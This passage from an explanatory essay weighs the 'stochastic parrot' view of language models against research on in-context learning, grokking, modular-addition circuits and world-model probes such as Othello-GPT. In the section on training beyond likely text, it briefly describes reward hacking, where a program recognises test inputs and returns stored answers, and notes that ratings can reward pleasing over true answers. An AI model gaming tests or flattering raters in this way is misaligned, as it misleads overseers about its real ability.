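Nguyen calls his results a description of the predictions and not an explanation, because they do not show in advance which rule will fit. His vocabulary of 32,678 tokens allows about 4 × 10³¹ sequences of seven, so most long sequences in new text never occurred in training. Prediction therefore requires selecting which earlier words to use, and Nguyen's comparison leaves that selection to the transformer.

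The fixed rule is a better test of the literal claim because it specifies every prediction beforehand. It matches more than half of the transformer's top predictions on the stories. But any two competent predictors will make the same predictions for easy words, such as "time" after "once upon a", however they work.

Other findings suggest that transformers don't simply count. During training on the stories, the transformer's predictions first approached the rules that use four tokens or fewer and later moved away from them, but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. A transformer can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers do worse than plain counting at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities. If transformers were essentially counting machines, they should do best at this task.

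Nguyen found little change in agreement between models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, even though the larger ones predicted text better. This gives some support to the view that statistics of short sequences account for much of what models of this size do with ordinary text. Nguyen thinks the best current models go well beyond rules based on these statistics, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that a similar analysis might work with rules about categories of words instead of particular words, but nobody knows whether a manageable set of such rules exists.

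### Seven claims under one phrase

People who call language models stochastic parrots may mean any of at least seven things, not counting the octopus argument's claim about reference. Only some of these imply that a model will fail under distribution shift.

| Claim about language models | Does it predict failure under distribution shift? | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They only chain words together by frequency | Yes | Success where word counts give no guidance |
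| They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Only if critics say which operation is missing and which tasks need it | Success on those tasks, or finding the operation inside a model |
| Their skill is a surface pattern left by optimisation | Yes | Repeated success far from the training data |
| They cannot revise beliefs, because training fixes their parameters | Yes, where the facts have changed since training | Correct use of new information in the prompt |
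| They have no goals of their own | No | Persistent pursuit of an aim, if critics accept that as having a goal |
| Nobody can hold them answerable for what they write, so they do not give reasons | No | A change in social practice, but no test score |
| They lack consciousness or some other non-computational ingredient | No | No performance of any kind |

The claim about word frequencies was true of n-gram models, but it is false of transformers if it means that they look up counts. The claim about fixed parameters was open to objection when it was first made, because GPT-3 could already learn a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). Critics can answer that this is not real belief revision, but then they are disputing what to call it and no longer predicting that models will fail to use new information.

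The claim about surface patterns is closest to the deflationary view, and researchers can test it directly by altering tasks. Pointing out that training only optimises a score, as its defenders sometimes do, does not rule out reasoning, because evolution also optimised human brains for something other than reasoning. Gary Marcus defends a testable version of the claim about missing operations. He thinks reasoning needs explicit symbols and variables, and that networks without them will generalise unreliably.

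Accountability is important regardless of test scores. A hospital may want a doctor to be responsible for every diagnosis, even if a program rarely makes mistakes. That is a good reason to limit what the program may decide, but it is not evidence about the program's error rate. Because "trust" can refer to both responsibility and reliability, it is easy to treat an argument about responsibility as evidence that the program will fail.

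### What the training objective leaves open

The parrot argument is often shortened to the claim that language models "only predict the next token". Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that this describes how a model acquires language and implies nothing about how it uses language afterwards.

In these arguments, next-token prediction is a way of showing a model which strings belong to a language. Suppose a language contains only "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "a dog ran". Taking the final word "ran" off every sentence that ends with it leaves "the cat" and "a dog". Mathematicians call this set a derivative of the language. A string belongs to the language if one can repeat this step for each of its words, from last to first, until nothing of the string is left. Each training example pairs a beginning, such as "a dog", with the word that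 comes next, so training demonstrates these steps for every string in the data. It does not specify how the network should work out the next word.

Many weather reports give temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, as in "20 °C (68 °F)". A network could predict the second number by storing every pair that occurs in the reports, or by multiplying the first by 1.8 and adding 32. Both methods reach the same loss on weather reports, but if a text about metalworking mentions 1,234 °C, only the formula gives 2,253 °F. The training objective is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which method a network has learned.

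This reply refutes the inference from "trained to predict text" to "only repeats text", but it is not evidence that a network has learned the formula. Gomes and Shyam accept this and say their argument implies nothing positive about the abilities of current systems. They also note that researchers can predict fairly well how a model's loss will fall as the model and its data grow, but that the loss is a poor guide to the model's performance on reasoning tests.

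Gomes and Shyam give a more ambitious answer to the octopus argument. Drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, they argue that evidence does not have to come straight from the senses. People have no direct contact with viruses or quarks, and learn about them from numbers and graphs on screens. Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton then used Kepler's result as evidence for a law of force. Someone can know that lead melts at 327.5 °C after forgetting where they learned it. Gomes and Shyam suggest that the octopus might also come to know about the islands if A and B reported enough about them.

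The comparison with physicists is incomplete because a physicist who studies quarks already knows what screens, numbers and instruments are, whereas the octopus starts without connecting any word to anything in the world. Bender and Koller can therefore accept that knowledge can be gained through chains of inference and still ask how the octopus could begin one.

Gomes and Shyam also argue that AI systems have knowledge because people have used their outputs to learn more about Go and protein folding. But an output can be useful evidence even if the system producing it knows nothing. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, and nobody thinks the thermometer knows the temperature. Whether people can rely on either one depends on whether its outputs stay accurate in new conditions, which past usefulness does not establish. Gomes and Shyam limit their claim to knowledge that people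 can state in sentences, and concede that current models lack practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle.

### Training beyond likely text

Defenders also point out that text prediction is only one stage of training. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the phrase "stochastic parrot" described models at that stage, when later training for specific tasks was still new.

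Later training can change what a model writes in a way that text prediction would not. Suppose 70% of the answers to a certain puzzle on the internet give the same wrong solution, and the rest give the right one. A model trained to predict those answers has the lowest loss if it gives the wrong solution a probability of 0.7. Developers can then let the model attempt the puzzle many times and reward only correct solutions. This pushes the probability of the right solution towards 1, even though it is still less common in the text. After such training, "it outputs the most likely continuation" is accurate only if "likely" means whatever the model now tends to write.

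The octopus argument's second premise also no longer holds with such training, since the model gets information besides form. Bender and Koller said their argument did not apply to systems that also learn from data about meaning. One of their examples was a record of conversations labeled by whether each had succeeded, which is similar to human ratings of a chatbot's answers.

None of this refutes the deflationary view. Training on rewards still adjusts parameters to improve a score, so it is curve fitting in the mathematical sense. The rewards cover only the tasks that developers chose, and a model may earn them through shortcuts. For example, if code is rewarded for passing certain tests, a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers will earn the reward but fail on any other input. Human ratings also reward answers people like, which are not always true.

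### What the parrot paper's authors said in 2026

Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell (and is a different person from Melanie Mitchell), published a post in March titled *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. As the title suggests, Mitchell (2026) limits the phrase to language models and does not apply it to AI systems in general. She says the models reproduce small stretches of text that are probable continuations, and are not designed to repeat their training text word for word.

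Mitchell defends the phrase mainly by arguing that it names a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. She is right that this does not follow, but rejecting fluency as evidence leaves open what other evidence might show.

Bender defended the phrase as well. In May, Bender (2026) looked back in *Stochastic Parrots* on five years of its use, which she had followed on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in how a new expression spreads. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary of her interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, she said that she had meant the phrase for language models that produce fluent text without understanding it, and never as an insult or as a label for all AI.

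Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article published in June, saying that the models behind current chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She compares them to ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Many users treated it as if it understood them. Bender explains that people make sense of any text by imagining what its author was trying to convey, even when there is no author. This is a good reason to distrust the impression a conversation leaves, but it applies much less to tests in which a computer checks the answer.

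The same article discusses training on human ratings only as an example of hidden labour. It does not consider whether the ratings supply the information that text alone was supposed to lack. The claim that a system "only" manipulates form therefore needs an argument beyond the 2020 paper, which excluded systems with richer training data.

Bender's strongest argument is that claims about a model's abilities extrapolate from finite tests and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. Her alternative hypothesis is that the system models which words tend to occur together and repeatedly outputs likely next words, which testers misread as reasoning. That hypothesis is also a claim about how the system produces its answers, so it needs the same kind of support.

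## Small networks trained from scratch on known rules

Researchers have difficulty establishing how a large language model produces its answers, partly because nobody can list everything in its training text or write down the rules that produced that text. They can avoid both problems by training a small network from scratch on data they generate from a rule they chose, so that they know the rule and every training example. They can then calculate what a network that had learned the rule would predict for a new case, and often what a network that had only memorised its examples would predict. Where these predictions differ, the trained network's output is evidence about what it learned.

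Most of this work concerns in-context learning or grokking. In-context learning experiments test whether a transformer can work out an unfamiliar function from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Grokking experiments train a network on part of a table of sums or products and test whether it can fill in the rest.

### Learning a function from the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1, followed by the query (3, 2). If every output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for some fixed weights, the first example gives w₁ = 2 and the second then gives w₂ = −1. The answer is 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

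In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues gave a transformer problems of this kind, with 20 numbers in each input. Every training prompt used a new linear function with randomly drawn weights. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and trained on 32 million such functions and no text. They then tested it on newly drawn functions.

Least squares recovers the weights exactly once a prompt contains 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Memorising the training functions could not have produced this accuracy, because even the best match among all 32 million would give an error of about 0.2 for a typical new function. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

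Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on kinds of prompts that it had not seen in training. The table gives its errors with 40 examples. Least squares makes no error in any of these cases.

| Change to the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Examples share one pattern of signs, query has another | 0.004 |
| Function's weights tripled | 0.03 |
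| Inputs doubled | 0.04 |
| Inputs cut to a third | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

In the test with signs, some coordinate might be positive in every example and negative in the query. The query then lies outside the convex hull of the examples, and averaging the outputs of the nearest examples would give a much larger error. The transformer still predicted well in this test, but did badly when the inputs were three times larger or smaller than usual. The rule holds in both cases, so the transformer had learned a procedure more general than memorization but less general than least squares.

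The same method worked for other families of functions. When the hidden function was a small decision tree, a transformer given 100 examples had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting such trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which alone determined the tree's output. The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on trees from the same distribution.

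### Gradient descent within a single run

A transformer's parameters don't change as it processes a prompt, so it must fit the function some other way. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer performs gradient descent on the prompt's examples during a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output.

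Start with all the weights of a linear model at zero, and take one step to reduce its squared error on the N examples in the prompt. With step size η, the model's prediction for a query x becomes

ŷ(x) = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The dot product xᵢ·x measures how similar an example is to the query. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine parts of its input, also takes dot products between those parts and uses them as weights in a sum. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified version called linear attention can compute this prediction exactly. The computation has the form of a kernel machine, with the prompt's examples in place of stored training examples.

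For the prompt with the query (3, 2), the dot products are 3 and 5. With η = 1, one step of gradient descent gives a prediction of (2 × 3 + 1 × 5)/2 = 5.5. The next three steps give 3.75, 4.25 and 4.06, which approach the correct answer of 4. A transformer with several stacked layers can perform several steps.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that whether training finds the weights for this is a separate question. In the simplest case, training does find them. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, its weights matched the ones they had built by hand, after a correction for overall scale. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked equally well.

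The trained layer also failed where gradient descent fails. Tripling all the inputs triples the outputs in the prompt and increases the dot products ninefold, so a single step of gradient descent predicts a value 27 times as large, while the true answer only triples. Tripling the function's weights instead triples both the prediction and the true answer, so the relative error stays the same. Garg's much larger transformer also handled tripled weights better than tripled inputs, although that alone doesn't establish that it used gradient descent.

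Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient descent steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described these transformers better. Transformers with standard attention matched the construction less closely. The researchers limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the algorithm a transformer most resembles depends on its depth. One-layer transformers most resembled a single gradient step, though not closely. Those with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero, and those with eight or more came closest to ordinary least squares. The researchers also trained probes on the internal activity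 of a 16-layer transformer. The probes could recover the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which the candidate algorithms use, around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. They recovered these quantities much less well from a control transformer trained on one fixed function, which had nothing to learn from its prompt. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the gradient descent account and argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. All of these proposed methods fit a linear function to the examples in the prompt, so whichever one the transformer uses, gradient descent on its parameters has produced a network that itself fits curves.

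### How many functions training needs

Garg's main experiment used new functions throughout training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead trained transformers on a fixed list of functions and varied the list's length. Each function had eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with noisy outputs.

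They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, a memorising predictor, assumes the hidden function is on the list and averages the listed functions, weighting each by how well it explains the examples. The second, ridge regression, makes the best predictions if the hidden function can be any function from the distribution that produced the list.

An example with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the list contains only the slopes −1 and 1, the hidden slope is 2, and the noise has variance 0.25. After one example, x = 1 and y = 2, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, and more examples cannot raise the estimate above 1. Ridge regression estimates 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 after that example and 32/(16 + 0.25) = 1.97 after 16 copies of it.

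With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new functions. As the list grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training prompts per function. This moved the transformer away from ridge regression when the list had 1,024 to 16,384 functions, but closer to it when the list had 32,768 or more. With these longer lists, further training on the same functions therefore improved its predictions for new ones.

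This result fits poorly with the idea that a network only matches its training data as closely as possible. For any finite list, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer fitted its training data less closely than that predictor but did much better on new functions. Enough extra training might eventually produce the memorising predictor, but when the researchers trained a smaller transformer four times as long, its threshold did not change.

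Raventós and colleagues tested a version of the objection that the transformer was interpolating between functions on the list. They blurred each listed function into a cloud of similar ones, choosing the amount of blur that gave the best results on new functions. The transformer still did better than this method. The threshold also grew slowly, from about 16,000 functions with eight weights to about 65,000 with 32. Covering the space of functions with only three values per weight would take 6,561 functions for eight weights, but almost two quadrillion for 32.

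Later work supports the basic pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that training on more varied tasks consistently moves transformers from memorising to generalising, in linear regression and in problems about drawing balls from urns. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a new measure of variety for linear regression. It studies this measure in transformers with linear attention, because earlier experiments found that they share many features with ordinary transformers.

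These "new" functions come from the same distribution as the functions on the list, so they are new only in a limited sense. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes Raventós's result as generalisation within the distribution, and studies linear functions from outside it.

### Function families outside the training mixture

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers on functions that did not belong to any training family. They first trained a transformer of the same size as Garg's on a mixture of two kinds of linear function, one using all 20 inputs and the other only two. The transformer identified the kind of function from the examples in a prompt, and predicted about as well as one trained on that kind alone.

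They then trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves of a single variable. It fitted each kind well. When the hidden function was a weighted sum of the two, the model did reasonably well if one dominated, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially.

This failure is evidence that the transformer had not become a general-purpose learner of functions, but it is weak evidence on whether the transformer had learned the rule that produced its data. Under that rule, every function was either a line or a wave, never a sum. An ideal statistician who was certain of the rule could not represent a sum either.

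A further test with sine waves is stronger evidence against the structural view. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer did well on fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. A wave with an extreme frequency follows the same formula as any other, so a network that had learned to fit the formula should have handled it. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training mixture covers the space of functions than on any general ability of the transformer.

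### Curve fitting over tasks

A deflationist can accept all of these results and reply that training is still curve fitting, except that each data point is a whole prompt rather than a single input with its output, as in ordinary regression. The fitted function maps prompts to predictions. On this account, the transformer handles a new linear function the way an ordinary network handles a new photograph, by having trained on many others from the same distribution.

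*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) supports this reply mathematically by explaining that an in-context learning algorithm can itself be the solution to an optimisation problem over a distribution of prompts. The reply also correctly implies that networks will have trouble with extreme frequencies and rescaled inputs, and it is consistent with the finding that the number of training functions matters.

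But accepting this reply means accepting much of what people usually want the curve-fitting claim to rule out. If the range of the data is a range of tasks, it includes functions that produced none of the training examples. A user could then have good reason to trust a network to learn a new function from a prompt, provided the function comes from a source that training covered well. The reply also doesn't explain why the transformer learned ridge regression when memorising the list would have lowered its training loss.

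The move from inputs to tasks also means that testers of such a network have to sample functions, just as testers of a diagnostic network have to sample hospitals. If they draw 500 new functions, request 1,000 predictions for each and count each prediction as right or wrong, the n in Hoeffding's inequality is 500. The 95% margin is 0.06, not the 0.002 that 500,000 independent predictions would give. A test on lines and waves would still not measure how well the network predicts sums of the two.

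Nobody knows how to draw a sample of tasks for language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, or how much the tasks in people's prompts differ from those in the text. A benchmark of 10,000 questions could contain 10,000 tasks or a few dozen, depending on what counts as one task.

### Grokking

In the grokking experiments, the network has to find one fixed rule during training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. For example, 60 + 50 is 110, which leaves a remainder of 13. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves showed that 13 comes after 12.

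In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps, and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Someone who stopped the run after 10,000 steps could reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised the training entries.

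Less training data made the delay longer. When networks trained on about 25% to 30% of the entries in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical training time by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

Some rules defeated the networks. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they did not generalise within the allowed 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. They simply memorised it. Like the task of finding a few relevant bits in a long string, this rule is short to write down but hard for training to find. (Longer training might have helped, as it did for division.)

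### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They examined the weights and found that the trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles on a circle.

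The method is easier to follow with modulus 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are placed at equal distances around a circle, so the number a has the angle 2πa/7. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn returns to the start, just as 7 becomes 0. The network would calculate 5 + 4 as follows.

1. It converts each number to a cosine and a sine. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
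2. It combines them using the standard identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar one for the sine. This gives −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of the angle for 9, which is also the angle for 2.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(9 − c)/7), which is largest when c and 9 have the same angle.

The first row of scores below comes from this calculation. The second row adds the scores from a circle where every angle is doubled.

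| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two frequencies | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest score in both rows, but adding the second frequency increases its margin over the next-highest scores from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more with modulus 113, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, in which the angles are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large as on the basic circle.

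Several kinds of evidence supported this account. Most of the network's internal quantities rose and fell periodically with the input numbers. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers replaced the outputs with that sum, the test loss fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the part of the output outside the formula was mostly making the network slightly worse.

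The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what that part does. Removing the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. This shows that the network uses the five key frequencies, which a successful probe alone would not show.

Gradient descent started from random weights, with a loss that only penalised wrong answers, and produced a compact and exact method of addition. This is strong evidence against the claim that fitted networks can contain only correlations between inputs and outputs.

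### Why the jump comes late

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. They divided training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the circular method while its memorised answers remain. Finally, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps in this last phase, when the general method is already in place.

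For a time, then, the network had a nearly complete general method but still scored low on held-out tests. Someone who judged it only by those tests would have known its current error rate but misjudged what it had learned. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that researchers usually derive measures of such hidden progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. They could not have used these measures to predict an ability whose mechanism they had not yet worked out.

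The review also describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a general one under weight decay. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of weight per training pair, and the circular method needs 2,000 units however many pairs there are. Weight decay would then favour memorising with 1,000 pairs and the circular method with 4,000. This explanation predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a smaller data set, and experiments confirmed it.

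The in-context learning experiments show a similar pattern. Raventós and colleagues found that with stronger weight decay, a transformer needed fewer functions in its list before it stopped memorising them. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation of grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint on the network, whereas Power and colleagues saw it in a million-step training run on division that used no weight decay.

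Research in 2026 has turned to why training finds the circular method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the choice of frequencies from the training data. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit of a two-layer network, and which one wins depends on the unit's random starting values. Weight decay later removes what is left of the other frequencies.

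*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a measure that doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network ended up using. It is the share of the variation in a network's internal features that depends only on the sum a + b. A feature that responds only to a scores 0, and one that gives the same value to all pairs with the same sum, such as 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, scores 1. A researcher still needs to know beforehand that the sum is what matters.

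### The same table and other machines

Critics can point out that these networks were never tested outside their training distribution. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku puzzle. The test pairs are a random selection from the same table as the training pairs, and every number in them also occurs in training. The network that learned addition modulo 113 can't take 113 or 500 as an input. Its angles are fractions of a circle divided into 113 parts, so it can't add modulo 114 either.

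The objection is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about trust. The circular method works for the whole table, but the researchers could also have checked the whole table directly. Still, calling the network's success interpolation in the everyday sense would be misleading. The symbols have no built-in order, so a pair such as (5, 4) has no neighbours whose answers one could average, and the network had to construct the circle before any symbols could count as nearby.

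Another objection is that grokking occurs in models that nobody would credit with understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between cases. They suggest it may occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports it on modular arithmetic itself, in a kernel machine that relearns its measure of similarity. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of mathematical table where researchers first saw it.

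These findings show that a late jump in test accuracy is not a sign of understanding, because the delay depends on details of training and can also occur in a simple regression. They don't affect the ablation evidence, which concerns what the network computes once it is trained. The kernel machine result is another example of a model that finds the rule even though it predicts by similarity to examples.

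### Differences from large models

The addition network trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs, and its data followed one exact rule without errors. No language model has trained on a comparable share of possible sentences, and the text used to train language models mixes countless rules with exceptions and mistakes. Power and colleagues found that training on even a slightly smaller share of possible inputs greatly delayed generalisation. That may not apply to text, where learning one pattern can help with another, but it is a reason for caution in extending results from small networks to language models.

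The in-context learning experiments also differ from language models in that their transformers received numbers directly rather than text cut into tokens. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but the loss barely fell. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn from prompts the way their transformers do.

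Size could change the results in either direction. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, larger transformers usually did better on unfamiliar prompts, even when their scores on ordinary prompts hardly differed. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, enlarging a small transformer raised the number of functions it needed in training before it stopped memorising, perhaps because it had more room to store them. So if a network with 9.5 million parameters fails, that is weak evidence that a model thousands of times larger will fail in the same way, and if it succeeds, the larger model still may not learn the general method.

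Nanda and colleagues suggest that a similar gradual build-up might lie behind abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. To test this, researchers would have to find the mechanism inside a large model, where they know the rule and the training examples less completely than they did for addition modulo 113.

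## Searches for world models inside networks

Researchers could work out the whole method of the network that adds modulo 113 because the network was tiny and they knew the mathematics. In larger networks, they usually look for just one part of the method, a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data, and the network uses it to produce its outputs. If a network relies on a world model, people have a reason to trust its outputs on new cases where the same rules hold.

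### What counts as a world model

People who argue about world models often mean different things by the term. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a definition that experimenters can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room w into an image α(w), and the network's early layers turn the image into internal activity f₁(α(w)). Later layers turn that activity into motor commands. A person could also describe the situation by marking the robot's position on a floor plan, φ(w). The internal activity contains a world model if some function g recovers this description from it:

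g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The equation only has to hold approximately, but g and φ both have to be simple. Researchers usually require g to be linear, which makes it a weighted sum of the internal numbers. Without a limit like this, every network would qualify, because one could pick any g and call its output the model.

Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases.

| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails |
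|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the state from the input | The input lists a walker's steps along a line, and the state is the walker's position |
| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers the state from the output | The network's task is to rate how positive a review is, and the state is the reviewer's mood |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | One part of the network contains the state, but the output depends only on another part |

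In the walker example, each step is +1 or −1, so the position is the starting point plus the sum of the steps, which is already a linear function of the input. Finding the position inside the network would therefore reveal little about what training achieved.

A network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews meets the causal condition. One of its units tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit determines the tone but not the exact characters, so this world model explains only part of the output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT. They expect at most "local" world models in general-purpose systems, which operate only on some kinds of input.

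The definition deliberately covers states and leaves out the rules by which they change, so a network could meet it and still predict badly what an action will do. The definition also depends on what happens inside the network, whereas Richens and his colleagues use theorems to infer a world model from behaviour. A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table has no world model under this definition.

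### Probes and edits

Researchers usually look for a world model with a probe. They run the trained network on many inputs and record the activity of one layer each time. They pair each record with the true state, which they compute separately. They then train the probe on most of the pairs to predict the state from the activity, leaving the network unchanged. The probe's error on the remaining pairs shows how well it can recover the state.

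A probe's low error may show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its inner layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its output is 3z₁. A linear probe can recover x₁ with no error as (z₁ + z₂)/2, but the network never uses x₁ separately from x₂. If the inputs are 5 and 3, then z₁ = 8, z₂ = 2 and the output is 24. Changing z₂ to 6 raises the probe's estimate of x₁ from 5 to 7, but the output is still 24.

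A flexible probe could also compute the state itself from a record of the input, and even a network with random weights preserves some of its input. Researchers therefore compare the probe's error with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Researchers test whether a network uses the state by intervening, in Pearl's sense, on its activity, as in the example with z₂. They change the activity until the probe decodes a different state, run the later layers, and check whether the output changes as the rules require.

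### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which the list of past moves does not include.

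Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. They did not give it the rules or the board, and they represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary symbol that did not indicate which squares were its neighbours.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that started with it, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. The removed games may share positions with the training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the network had never received those sequences.

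The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached in any layer. The championship version of the network was trained on about 112,000 games between expert players.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
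| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one on a network with random weights, so it could not easily work out the board by itself. On the network trained with random games, it correctly identified more than 98% of the squares. It was less accurate on the network trained with championship games, which also predicted illegal moves 5% of the time. That network had far fewer training games, and experts avoid many legal moves, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the quantity and variety of training games.

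To test whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed one square of it at a time. They applied gradient descent to the internal activity until the probe classified the square as the new colour. They repeated the edit in later layers because those layers also draw on unedited activity from earlier moves. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move in the network's list counts as two errors, because a legal move is then missing.

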